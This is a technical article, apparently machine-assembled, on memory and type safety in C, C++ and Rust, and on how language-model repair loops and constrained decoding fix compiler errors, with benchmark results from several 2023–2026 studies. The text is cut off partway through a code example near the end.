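# Automated repair of memory-safety and type-safety errors, and the limits of patches written by language models

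## Memory errors, type errors and the tools that report them

Automated program repair uses software to correct faults in other software. In its newest form, a large language model edits the code, and a compiler or run-time error detector checks the edit. This works best for faults that a tool can locate exactly, such as memory-safety and type-safety errors. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to access, for example beyond the end of an array. It is type-safe if it uses values only in ways their declared types allow.

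Memory-safety errors do the most damage in C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems, browsers and device firmware, because programmers manage memory by hand in them. Google cites an estimate that memory-safety errors account for about 70% of severe vulnerabilities in code written in such languages, and says they account for 75% of the flaws that attackers exploited before a fix existed. The compiler for Rust, a language for the same kinds of software, rejects most of these errors before the program runs.

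### Five errors

The first four examples below are in C, and an ordinary C compiler will build all of them, perhaps with a warning. The last is in Rust and does not compile.

| Error | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use-after-free | `free(p); x = *p;` | The program reads memory it has already given back, which may by now hold something else. |
| Out-of-bounds access | `int a[4]; a[4] = 7;` | The array has elements 0 to 3, so the write lands on whatever lies next to it. |
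| Double free | `free(p); free(p);` | The second call can corrupt the records of which memory is free. |
| Data race | `count++;` in two threads at once, with no lock | Both threads read the old value, both write back the same new one, and one increment vanishes. |
| Type mismatch | `let n: u32 = "seven";` | The declared type allows a whole number, and the value is text. |

The four C examples all have undefined behaviour, which means the C standard places no requirements on what the compiled program does. A crash is the better outcome, but more often the program continues with wrong data, or works for years until a new compiler version arranges memory differently. Compilers also optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never happens, so they may delete a safety check that matters only if it does. An attacker who can influence what is stored in a freed block of memory can sometimes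 take over the program.

Memory safety and type safety depend on each other, even though type errors look less dangerous than memory errors. If a program could use any number as a pointer, it could read any address.

### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

Rust's compiler prevents memory errors by enforcing three rules about which code may use a value and for how long. Every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable, and the program releases the value when the owner goes out of scope. Assigning the value to another variable moves ownership, so after `let b = a;`, where `a` holds a text string, the compiler rejects any further use of `a`. Because each value has only one owner, the program releases it only once, which prevents double frees.

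Other code can borrow a value, which means reaching it through a reference. At any moment there may be several shared references, which ordinarily allow only reading, or a single mutable reference, which also allows changes, and never both kinds together. The third rule concerns lifetimes. A reference's lifetime is the stretch of the program over which it must stay valid, and it may not extend past the life of the value it refers to. The part of the compiler that enforces borrowing and lifetimes is the borrow checker. Here is a program that it rejects:

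```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{first}");
```

The variable `v` is a vector, an array that can grow. When a vector runs out of room, `push` copies its contents to a larger block of memory and frees the old one. The reference `first` would then point into the freed block, and the last line would be a use-after-free. The equivalent C++ compiles, but Rust's borrow checker rejects this code because the second line creates a shared reference that is still used on the fourth line, and `push` in between requires a mutable one. The checker detects this conflict without any information about how vectors grow, and the error message marks all three places.

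The rule makes the compiler reject some harmless programs. It rejects this one even if the vector has spare room and nothing would move.

The rule of many readers or one writer is also Rust's main protection against data races. Two labels on types, `Send` and `Sync`, complete that protection by marking whether a value may move to another thread and whether threads may share it. The compiler usually cannot determine an array index in advance, so it adds a bounds check that runs with the program. If the index is out of bounds, the program panics, Rust's term for stopping with an error, before it touches the memory.

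### Unsafe blocks and sound interfaces

Some code cannot follow these rules. A driver has to write to a hardware address, and many Rust libraries wrap older C libraries whose code the Rust compiler does not see. For such cases Rust has the unsafe block, a marked region where the programmer may perform operations the compiler cannot check and is responsible for making them safe. These operations include following raw pointers (bare addresses with no lifetime attached) and calling functions marked unsafe, such as C functions (Momeu and Sen, 2026, *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*). A programmer can also declare manually that a type meets the requirements of `Send` or `Sync`. Rust's other checks still apply inside an unsafe block, so the borrow checker examines ordinary references and a type mismatch is an error.

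Unsafe code normally sits inside a function that looks safe from outside, and whether that outside keeps its word is the question of soundness. An interface is sound if no program written only in safe Rust can cause undefined behaviour through it. This function fails the test:

```rust
fn first(v: &[u8]) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *v.get_unchecked(0) }
}
```

The function `first` returns the first byte of a list without a bounds check. The call `first(&[])`, which passes an empty list, contains no unsafe code but reads memory outside the list. The function is unsound even if every existing caller passes a non-empty list, because soundness, as Momeu and Sen define it, requires a function to be harmless for any arguments of the right types and any sequence of calls or use of threads that the compiler accepts. One remedy is to test for an empty list. The other is to mark `first` itself as unsafe and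 document that the list must not be empty, which leaves the out-of-bounds read possible and makes each caller responsible for preventing it.

Real cases are harder to spot. Momeu and Sen give one from `ssh2`, a Rust wrapper around a C library for secure remote login. Its function `auth_methods` returns text stored in a buffer that the C library owns and frees at the next call. A program that calls the function twice and then prints the first result reads freed memory, even with a setting that forbids unsafe code in the file. The borrow checker accepts this because the Rust types do not express that the text is valid only until the next call. Returning a separate copy of the text would prevent the problem.

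### What acceptance by the compiler guarantees

If a program consists only of safe Rust and every interface it calls is sound, then no run of it has undefined behaviour, whatever the input and however its threads interleave. A test checks only the runs it executes.

Rust's safety guarantees depend on underlying code that has faults. Much of Rust's standard library is unsafe code behind safe interfaces, and Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reported bugs there that let programs written entirely in safe Rust trigger undefined behaviour.

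Rust's safety also depends on the compiler being correct. In October 2026 a GitHub user, jsnell, showed in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment* that an 11-year-old bug makes the compiler accept some programs it should reject. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains that these programs put a short-lived reference into a field declared to hold only long-lived data. Clean-up code that relies on the declaration can then read freed memory. Two months later, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reported another compiler bug. The company had asked its model Claude to prove that safe Rust is type-safe. According to *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026), Claude produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads freed memory.

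This probably matters little for accidental errors. The Rust project's view is that exploiting the October hole takes deliberately malicious code, and millions of programs went 11 years without hitting it. The compiler gives weaker assurance against an author, human or machine, who is searching for any program it will accept.

A larger limit is that the guarantee doesn't cover everything a program should do, even when every assumption holds. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) separates universal properties, such as memory safety, which every program should have, from properties particular to one program, such as the rule that each voter votes once. A language can enforce the universal properties on every program it accepts, but it can't check the others unless somebody writes them down. For example, a function that should return the larger of two numbers but returns the smaller still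 type-checks. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) gives the example of an administrator's page that doesn't check whether the visitor is an administrator, a vulnerability that is possible in any language.

A program that the Rust compiler accepts can still stop running. An out-of-range index causes a panic, and so does calling `unwrap()`, a common shorthand for taking a result on the assumption that nothing failed, when something did fail. A panic is safe by Rust's definition, but for someone who depends on the program it may be no better than a crash. Safe Rust can also leak memory. For example, two values that each hold a counted reference to the other are never released. The borrow checker does not prevent such leaks, and a program that leaks for long enough runs out of memory.

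### Sanitizers and Miri

The Rust compiler checks source code statically, that is, without running it. The check covers every path through every function, including error branches that rarely run. C and C++ have no static check that covers as much, so their programmers rely mostly on dynamic tools, which check the program as it runs.

A sanitizer instruments a program by adding instructions at compile time, so that the program reports memory errors when they occur. AddressSanitizer, the best known, records which bytes the program may access. It leaves forbidden gaps around each block of memory and delays the reuse of freed blocks. Before each read or write, the added code checks this record. If the access is illegal, the program stops and prints the kind of error and the line responsible. For a use-after-free, it also prints the lines that allocated and freed the block. Other sanitizers detect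 data races, reads of uninitialized memory, leaks, and operations that C leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow.

Sanitizers work on the compiler's intermediate form of a program, where C and Rust look alike, so they can follow an error from one language into the other. Momeu and Sen point out that, for the same reason, sanitizers do not check rules that exist only in Rust. Miri, a Rust interpreter, does check such rules. It executes a program step by step and detects undefined behaviour on the paths the run takes, including invalid values (such as a boolean that is neither true nor false) and forbidden overlaps between references. Rust has not settled its official rules on overlapping references, so Miri applies an experimental version, and violations of these rules do not corrupt memory with today's compilers. A more practical limitation is that Miri can run hardly any foreign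 code, which excludes many of the C wrappers where unsound interfaces arise.

All these tools miss an error unless the program runs on an input that triggers it. Suppose a C function copies a user's name, `n` bytes long, into a 64-byte buffer without comparing `n` with 64. AddressSanitizer reports the faulty line when the name is 100 bytes long, but reports nothing when it is ten bytes long, although the bug is still there.

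According to the documentation of Rust's *Miri*, code is definitely unsound if Miri finds undefined behaviour in it. If Miri finds none, the result applies only to one way of using the code in one execution, and there may be many others. Miri can repeat a test under different random seeds, 64 by default, to vary memory addresses and the order in which threads run, but its developers say that this still covers nowhere near all possible executions.

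Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, greatly widens the coverage. Google's public fuzzing service for open-source projects had helped to find more than 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects by late 2024. But Google (2024) concluded that even thorough fuzzing does not give high assurance, because people kept finding vulnerabilities in extensively fuzzed code.

### Accepted code, plausible patches and correct patches

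Three terms distinguish these levels of evidence. Accepted code is code that compiles. A plausible patch passes every check run on it, whether by the compiler, a sanitizer or a test suite. A correct patch removes the fault on every path and keeps the intended behaviour.

For the function with the 64-byte buffer, the proof of concept (the input that triggers the vulnerability) could be a hundred-byte name. A patch that rejects only names of exactly a hundred bytes is plausible if that input is the only check, but it doesn't fix the error. A patch that rejects any `n` above 64 looks much better. But if `n` is a signed integer, a negative value passes the comparison, and the copying routine interprets it as a very large length. This patch is also plausible but wrong, and many human reviewers would miss the mistake. Deleting the copy removes the memory error on every path, but it also stops the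 program from storing names.

Whether a patch that cuts long names off at 64 bytes is correct depends on what the function is for, and compilers and sanitizers don't have that information. If the program uses names to tell accounts apart, it will now treat two names that share their first 64 bytes as the same account, and the patch will have replaced a memory error with a different kind of security hole. A patch is plausible if it passes the available checks, so a single new test can show that it is wrong. To be correct, it must also do what the function was intended to do, which often no one has written down.

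The Anthropic study of December 2026 gives some idea of how much that missing statement matters, although it concerned finding bugs, not repairing them. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code around 21 old logic bugs, errors in which software breaks one of its own implicit rules. When the model reviewed the code alone, it rediscovered 11 of the bugs. When it was also given the rule, it rediscovered 20. A second method, in which the model tries to prove the code correct, found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it. Fuzzing with the model's help found none without the rule and one with it. Fuzzers rely on crashes or sanitizer reports, which logic bugs seldom produce.

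### The record of memory-safe languages in Android

The best evidence that static checks work in practice comes from Android. Around 2019, the Android team began to write new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, according to Google. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from more than 220 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so the drop in share was not merely due to an increase in other flaws.

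This worked even though most of the code remained unsafe. Google's explanation is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and their number decays as people find and fix them. If a vulnerability survives λ years on average, the density in code of age *t* is proportional to e^(−t/λ). With λ at 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, five-year-old code has about 7.4 (e²) times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A team that stops adding unsafe code therefore gets most of the benefit without rewriting existing code.

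Vander Stoep also compares vulnerability densities. In Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, the team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, a buffer overflow in an image decoder that it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on one event. By the usual statistics for rare events, the true number could be as high as five or six, or about 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure.

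The comparison has other weaknesses. The C and C++ figure is historical and reflects many years of searching and attacks, while the Rust code is newer and fewer people have tried to break it. AI agents that audited widely used Rust libraries in 2026 found many unsound interfaces. The team also chose which components to write in Rust. These effects would still have to be implausibly large to account for a gap of that size.

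The figures also bear on the common suspicion that unsafe Rust is as bad as C. About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had the same vulnerability density as C and C++, they alone would have contained around 200 vulnerabilities.

Nearly all of this describes code written before AI agents did much of the writing. Google said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 50% in autumn 2025, shortly before Vander Stoep's post appeared (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*). The 5 million lines had built up over the years before that. The number of known flaws has also changed. Android's November 2026 update alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Vander Stoep lists the extra scrutiny that unsafe blocks receive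 among the likely reasons for unsafe Rust's good record, so that record reflects the work of Android's reviewers as well as the language.

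## How a model repairs an error the compiler reports

When the Rust compiler rejects a program, it prints an error code, the lines that conflict and often a suggested change. A repair loop gives this message and the surrounding code to a language model, applies the model's edit, and compiles again. It repeats this until no errors remain or the tool gives up.

### An example: a string changed while part of it is in use

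Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, give an example of the code that a model might write when asked to strip a fixed-size header from a message and format the rest for a log (condensed here):

```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..HEADER_LEN];
    msg.drain(..HEADER_LEN);
    let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
    let lines = msg.lines().count();
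    format!("{prio} {lines}: {msg}")
}
```

The variable `tag` is a slice, a reference to part of a string, in this case the header. The call to `drain` removes the header from the string, and the next line uses `tag` to find out whether the message has high priority. The compiler rejects this with the following message, slightly shortened here ("immutable" is its word for a shared borrow):

```
error[E0502]: cannot borrow `*msg` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable
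2 |     let tag = &msg[..HEADER_LEN];
  |                --- immutable borrow occurs here
3 |     msg.drain(..HEADER_LEN);
  |     ^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^^ mutable borrow occurs here
4 |     let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
  |                --- immutable borrow later used here
```

The same rule stopped the program with the growing vector, but here the damage would be different. `drain` moves the remaining text forward into the space the header occupied. Without the check, `tag` would refer to the start of the message body, and the program would continue with a priority read from the wrong text.

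One right repair copies the header:

```rust
let tag = msg[..HEADER_LEN].to_string();
```

`to_string` creates a new string that owns its text, so the borrow of `msg` ends on this line and `drain` is free to change the original. The other right repair keeps the slice and computes `prio` before the change:

```rust
let tag = &msg[..HEADER_LEN];
let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
msg.drain(..HEADER_LEN);
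```

The borrow ends at its last use, which now comes before `drain`. This version avoids allocating memory on every call. Copying is better if later code also needs the header's text.

Tools have made both kinds of repair without a language model. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes Rust-Lancet, a 2024 tool that inserts copies or reorders statements by fixed rules and checks that the program's output stays the same. It repaired a large majority of 160 real ownership errors and never introduced a wrong fix. But its rules cover only ownership errors and are hard to extend to lifetimes, as Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Rust-doctor*. A language model can attempt to repair any error, but without Rust-Lancet's check that the output stays the same.

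### The loop step by step

Microsoft Research's RustAssistant was an early repair loop for Rust, and its algorithm is simple enough to set out in full. Deligiannis and Mehrotra (2023), in *Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs*, describe these steps:

1. RustAssistant compiles the project and lists the errors. It identifies each one by its code, message and file, and ignores the line number, because edits shift lines.
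2. It picks one error to start an "error group" and saves a snapshot of the project.
3. It cuts out the 50 lines before and after every place that the message mentions.
4. It puts the message and these snippets into a prompt that asks for a fix, and tells the model not to use unsafe code or change anything unnecessary.
5. The model returns one or more alternative edits, five in the more thorough setting. RustAssistant tries each and keeps the one that leaves the fewest errors.
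6. It compiles again. Any new errors that the edit caused join the group, and the tool repeats steps 3 to 6 until the group is empty.
7. If a round leaves the group unchanged, or the group has contained more than 100 different errors, RustAssistant restores the snapshot and goes on to the next error.

For `fmt_msg`, all three places in the message fall within one snippet. In RustAssistant's format, an edit that copies the header would look like this:

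```
ChangeLog:1@src/lib.rs
FixDescription: Copy the header so that it no longer borrows from msg.
OriginalCode@2-2:
[2]     let tag = &msg[..HEADER_LEN];
FixedCode@2-2:
[2]     let tag = msg[..HEADER_LEN].to_string();
```

The model has to repeat the original line, and the tool rejects the edit if that line doesn't match the one in the file. Here the lines match, the program compiles, and the loop ends after one round.

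### What RustAssistant's 74% measured

Deligiannis and Mehrotra tested the tool on three sets of faulty code. The table shows the best result for each set with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

| Test set | What counted as fixed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 270 small programs, each written to trigger one error code | Compiles and passes a unit test | 250 (93%) |
| 50 programs from questions on the site Stack Overflow | Compiles and passes a unit test | 37 (74%) |
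| 182 saved versions ("commits") of the 100 most used Rust libraries | Compiles | 134 (74%) |

Rastogi and Deligiannis (2025), in *LLMs for safe low-level programming*, quoted the last figure as an accuracy of roughly 74% on real compilation errors, but it is the share of commits in which the tool removed every error. The tool removed 91% of the 925 individual errors, but a commit with one error left still doesn't compile. The tests excluded errors involving unsafe code, foreign functions or build settings.

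A commit counted as fixed if it compiled, so Deligiannis and Mehrotra read all 134 commits the tool had fixed. In 55, the errors, such as a missing semicolon, had essentially only one possible fix. In 41 more, the repairs matched what the developers had done, and in 29 they differed but seemed to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. The remaining nine changed its behaviour. If those nine count as failures, the success rate falls from 74% to 69%.

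Some of these nine patches were plainly wrong, and deleted code or rewrote unrelated functions. Others were guesses that a person might also have got wrong. For example, Rust requires a `match` statement to handle every variant of a type. When one is missing, the compiler can name it but cannot determine what the program should do in that case. One of the small programs applied the operator `<<=` with the value 2.0 to a floating-point number, which Rust does not allow. GPT-4 replaced the operator with multiplication but kept the 2.0. The repaired program compiled but failed a unit test, because it doubled the number, whereas shifting a number left by two places multiplies it by four.

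Marked edits and error groups both made a large difference, at least for the weaker GPT-3.5. When the model returned whole revised snippets instead, it tended to make unrelated changes, and the share of commits fixed fell from 36% to 9%. Without error groups, the share of individual errors fixed fell from 55% to 14%, because one error that the model couldn't fix would lead to more and more changes, each with new errors.

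These results are from 2023, but compiler feedback still helps much newer models. In July 2026, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that this feedback cut the average share of outputs that failed to compile from 66% to 21%.

### Local and structural errors

Many errors are local, meaning that a small edit near the marked place removes them without changes elsewhere in the program. These include missing imports, misspelled names and most mismatched types. Rastogi and Deligiannis describe a program that compares two verbosity levels with `>=`, although the type for these levels doesn't support comparison. The compiler names the missing trait (a set of operations that a type can support), and adding it to the type's definition fixes the error. Models now handle such errors so routinely that *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (2026), a study of tools that convert C code, gives a model five attempts to fix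 them before examining the errors that remain.

A structural error requires a different decision about who owns the data. Deligiannis and Mehrotra take one from Stack Overflow, which looks like this with more descriptive names:

```rust
struct Cache { entries: RwLock<HashMap<String, Item>> }

impl Cache {
    fn get(&self, name: String) -> &Item {
        let mut table = self.entries.write().unwrap();
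        table.entry(name).or_insert(Item::new())
    }
}
```

The function `get` locks a table that several threads share, finds an entry and returns a reference to it. But `get` releases the lock when it returns, so another thread could change or delete the entry while the caller is still reading it. The compiler marks the line that returns the reference, although the real problem is that the table alone owns its entries. The accepted solution is to store each entry in an `Arc`, a pointer that counts its users and frees the value when none remain. GPT-4 needed two rounds. It first changed `get` to return an `Arc`, which caused a type mismatch with the table's declaration, and then changed the declaration. In a larger program, every other function that uses the table might need a change too. This is why RustAssistant groups the errors caused by an edit with the original error.

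The kind of error only roughly predicts how hard it is to repair. One edited line repairs the borrow error in `fmt_msg`, even though a borrow error sounds structural. An error that looks simple can also be hard to repair. *AdaTrans* (2026), a tool that translates small C programs into Rust, produced one program that failed because it multiplied two different types of integer, normally an easy mistake to fix. GPT-4o-mini, the small model behind the tool, tried one conversion after another, but none worked. The draft had kept the global tables of the C original. The tool succeeded only after it discarded two drafts and the model wrote a third in which functions received the tables as parameters.

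### Errors in whole repositories

In *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents*, Xiang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded the errors that come up in larger jobs. They collected 500 tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, from 34 popular Rust projects and gave every task to each of four agents. An agent is a program in which a model searches, edits and runs code. Each agent received the task description and the whole project. A patch succeeded if it passed the developers' tests, which the agents could not see. The developers' fixes typically changed about 40 lines in four files.

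The best combination of agent and model, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 21.2% of the tasks. OpenHands ran into about three compilation errors per task. Across the agents, 44% of compilation errors concerned names, imports and project layout, and another 33% concerned types and traits. None of the 13 most common error codes comes from Rust's borrow checker. These counts understate borrow errors somewhat, because the compiler checks borrowing only after it has resolved names and types. Even so, these agents evidently failed more often at navigating a project than at handling ownership.

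Compilation was not the main obstacle. An agent normally reproduces a bug before trying to fix it, so that it can tell whether the fix works. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the bug in 55.5% of tasks, and its success rate dropped by 42% when Xiang and colleagues removed this step. Misconfigured dependencies, which are unrelated to the bug, caused about half of the failed reproductions.

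Xiang and colleagues therefore built an agent called RustForger, which creates a clean test project and imports the faulty one into it. RustForger can also trace a run, recording which functions the program calls and with what values. With the same model, it reproduced 67.3% of the issues and resolved 28.6%. In a trial on 200 tasks, the separate test project raised the number resolved from 42 to 47, and tracing raised it to 59. The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would do much better. But any model needs to reproduce a fault to check that a patch has removed it, and with a compiler error this step is already done.

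### Training a model on injected errors

Training data contains relatively few ownership errors, because programmers rarely publish code that doesn't compile. Yang and colleagues produced examples by breaking working code. Their system, Rust-doctor, took functions from the 30 most downloaded Rust libraries, sorted them into clusters of similar functions and drew evenly from each cluster. A small language model altered each function, for instance by swapping statements or changing a lifetime. In the corrected `fmt_msg` that computes `prio` early, swapping the last two of the three lines shown would recreate the original error. Rust-doctor kept an altered function if the compiler reported an ownership or lifetime error of the desired kind, and used the original function as the correct answer. The method yielded 9,467 examples, and Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of them for testing.

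Rust-doctor also gives the model information that the source code contains only indirectly. The borrow checker works on the compiler's mid-level intermediate representation (MIR), which splits a function into blocks of simple operations and records which block can follow which. The compiler doesn't normally output MIR for a program with errors, so Yang and colleagues changed the order of its steps. An encoder turns each block *i* into a vector, a list of numbers *vᵢ*, and Rust-doctor combines these into a single vector for the function:

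*H* = Σ *αᵢvᵢ*

The weights *αᵢ* are positive and add up to 1. The system learns them in training, so that larger weights go to blocks likely to contain the cause of an error. The model receives *H* together with the source code and the error message.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in this way. They measured both how often its first answer compiled and how often it was correct, because a model can remove many errors by deleting the faulty line.

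| Version of the model | Compiles | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without this training | 23.9% | 16.6% |
| Trained on randomly chosen functions, with MIR | 31.7% | 28.4% |
| Trained on evenly chosen functions, without MIR | 44.3% | 43.9% |
| Trained on evenly chosen functions, with MIR | 50.6% | 47.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the training data. Evenly chosen examples alone raised the share of correct answers by 27 percentage points, and MIR added four. Yang and colleagues credit MIR with a larger gain, but the comparison they cite uses the version trained without MIR. Training also reduced the share of repairs that compiled but were wrong from seven percent to three.

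The trained model beat much larger models of the time, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 did better when the lifetimes of two variables didn't match. The comparison favours the trained model because its test errors came from the same process as its training examples. Yang and colleagues are unsure how closely injected errors resemble those programmers make.

### Why some loops never finish

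Deligiannis and Mehrotra saw RustAssistant get stuck in cycles in which the model proposed a fix and reversed it in the next round. Structural errors make such cycles more likely. According to *AdaTrans*, the compiler reports an ownership conflict at the line that breaks a rule, which may be far from the design decision that caused it. The compiler's suggestions, such as adding a copy, also aim only to make that line compile. A model that follows each message separately can produce patches that conflict with one another.

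A model can also get stuck because it has too little knowledge of the language. In *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) had models translate app screens from Android and iOS into ArkTS, a strict relative of TypeScript used on Huawei's phones. With up to five rounds of compiler feedback, the share of files that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got to compile rose from 26% to 85% for Android and from 25% to 95% for iOS. Coding agents built on three large models reached 98% to 100%. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B rose from 0% to only 20% for Android and 6% for iOS. Many of its remaining errors were calls to functions or properties that don't exist, such as a font weight named `SemiBold`. The compiler can report such an error, but the model still has to supply the right name.

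*AdaTrans* measured how the chance of a successful repair falls when the same category of error keeps recurring. After the first error of a given category, the tool had a 51% chance of reaching a working program within the next five rounds. The chance was 37.5% after three such errors in a row, 9% after four and zero after five, though the last two figures rest on only 11 and 7 cases. The tool therefore discards its draft at the fourth error in a row and starts translating the C program again. It solved 85% of 104 programming problems with this rule, compared with 67% without it. Restarting at the second error in a row gave 73%, because it cut off repairs that were still making progress. Each of these figures comes from a single run with GPT-4o-mini, so the best number of attempts may well differ for a stronger model.

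RustAssistant also reverts when it is stuck, but only to the code it started with. This is right for a programmer's own project, which can't be rewritten from scratch, but it leaves any structural error in the original code unfixed.

A repair loop that ends with code that compiles may have solved only the easier part of the problem. As AdaTrans worked through its tasks, compiler errors became rarer, and by the 19th round 86% of the failures were programs that compiled but gave wrong output. A simpler version of the tool, which stopped as soon as the code compiled, produced compiling code for 97% of the problems and correct code for 47%. The same model had an estimated 61% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 20 independent attempts without feedback. This comparison slightly favors the independent attempts, because finding the correct one among 20 requires tests, which the simpler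 version didn't use. The full tool, which runs tests in every round and adapts its prompts to the kind of error, solved 81% on average over three runs, even though slightly fewer of its programs compiled.

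## Checking a program while the model is still writing it

The repair loops described so far run the compiler only after the model has finished a file or an edit, and by then an early mistake may have spread. If a model gives a variable the wrong type near the top of a file, every later line that relies on the variable can also be wrong, and the compiler reports an error for each. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues found that compiler reports on finished Rust files contained 13.8 error messages on average, and sometimes several hundred. In the median faulty file, the model wrote another 89 lines after the first error.

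Coding agents decide for themselves when to compile, which creates a further problem. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents built on three mid-sized open models as they worked on C, C++ and TypeScript projects. Depending on the model, 24% to 37% of attempts introduced a compiler error, and 30% to 74% of those attempts still had one in the final patch. Sometimes the agent never compiled the file again after breaking it. Successful repairs took up 15% to 27% of the time and output in the attempts that needed them, although more than half changed only one to five lines.

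### Constrained decoding

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one. Constrained decoding adds a prefix checker, which tests whether the text so far, including the new token, could still become a valid program. If it couldn't, the software sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. If the checker is reliable, any program the model finishes is valid.

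Early versions checked only syntax, which removes few errors. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, found that 94% of the compilation errors in TypeScript code written by models were type errors, so they built a prefix checker for types. One of their examples is this unfinished function:

```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
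  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The model CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile because `parseInt` takes text and `num` is a number. An ordinary type checker can't help, since it rejects any unfinished program. The prefix checker searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that produce one type from another. It finds that `.toString()` turns a number into text, so it allows that continuation and forbids the comma. CodeLlama then wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

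Mündler and colleagues tested six open models on two standard sets of short exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote or translated programs, type constraints removed 75% of the compilation errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. A perfect syntax check would have removed 9% and 5%. The share of newly written programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms.

Even this small gain is partly due to how they measured it. Their checker covers only part of TypeScript, so they used it only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile. Such programs fail their tests anyway, so the second attempt could raise the score but never lower it. When *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same checker to every program, with the same six models, the models passed more tests without it in every comparison except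 two, in which the difference wasn't significant. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, passed 82.3% of the HumanEval exercises without the checker and 72.3% with it.

The cause was valid code that the checker rejected. TypeScript lets a program call a function defined further down, but the checker doesn't. In one exercise, a model began writing a call to a helper named `isPalindrome` that it had not yet defined. The checker blocked the name partway through, and the model instead called `isNaN`, an unrelated built-in function. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time. Without constraints, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that the real compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

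Biagiola and colleagues then tried TOML, a format for configuration files that is simple enough for a checker to accept every valid file. Constraints improved the TOML results by 2.5% for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. When the researchers removed features from the checker, the share of correct outputs fell by up to 97%. They also trained two models to avoid the TypeScript features that the checker lacked. This narrowed the gap between constrained and unconstrained results, and closed it in one of four comparisons, but partly because the unconstrained results got worse.

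A checker that accepts all of a large language is hard to build. The one for part of TypeScript took 11,249 lines of code and made generation 39% to 52% slower. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't release in full. *ChopChop* (2025) is a programmable framework for such constraints, including type safety. But Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues know of no constrained decoder for Rust, whose borrowing rules are much harder to check on unfinished code.

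Constrained decoding also can't change code that the model has already written. In `fmt_msg`, the function that deletes a message's header while `tag` still refers to it, the error becomes unavoidable when the model writes the dot in `let prio = tag.`. A constrained decoder for Rust would have to allow `tag`, because those letters could begin a longer name, such as that of a function defined later, but it would forbid the dot. The model would then have to extend `tag` into a different name. It could not change the line that creates `tag`, and it would get no explanation of why the dot was forbidden.

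### Closing an unfinished program

In July 2026, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues introduced generative compilation, which checks unfinished code but lets the model start again with an error message when the check fails. Some evidence suggests that the content of the message matters. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) planted single type errors in small programs and varied what they told a coding agent. With a small open model, the agent repaired 34% of the programs when it saw only the failed tests, 42% when it usually saw only the two conflicting types, and 53% when it saw every expression involved in the conflict.

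To get such messages from the ordinary Rust compiler, generative compilation turns the unfinished program into a complete one. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues call the component that does this a sealor. When `fmt_msg` has reached `let prio = tag.`, the sealor produces this:

```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..HEADER_LEN];
    msg.drain(..HEADER_LEN);
    &tag;
    hole_val()
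}
```

The sealor copies the finished lines unchanged. From the unfinished line it keeps only the use of `tag`, and it closes the function with a placeholder and a bracket. The compiler reports the same borrow conflict it would report for the finished function. The tool then translates the positions in the message back to the model's text, so the model never receives the sealed version.

A placeholder must not cause errors of its own. `hole_val()` stands for a value of whatever type the surrounding code requires, and its definition is one line:

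```rust
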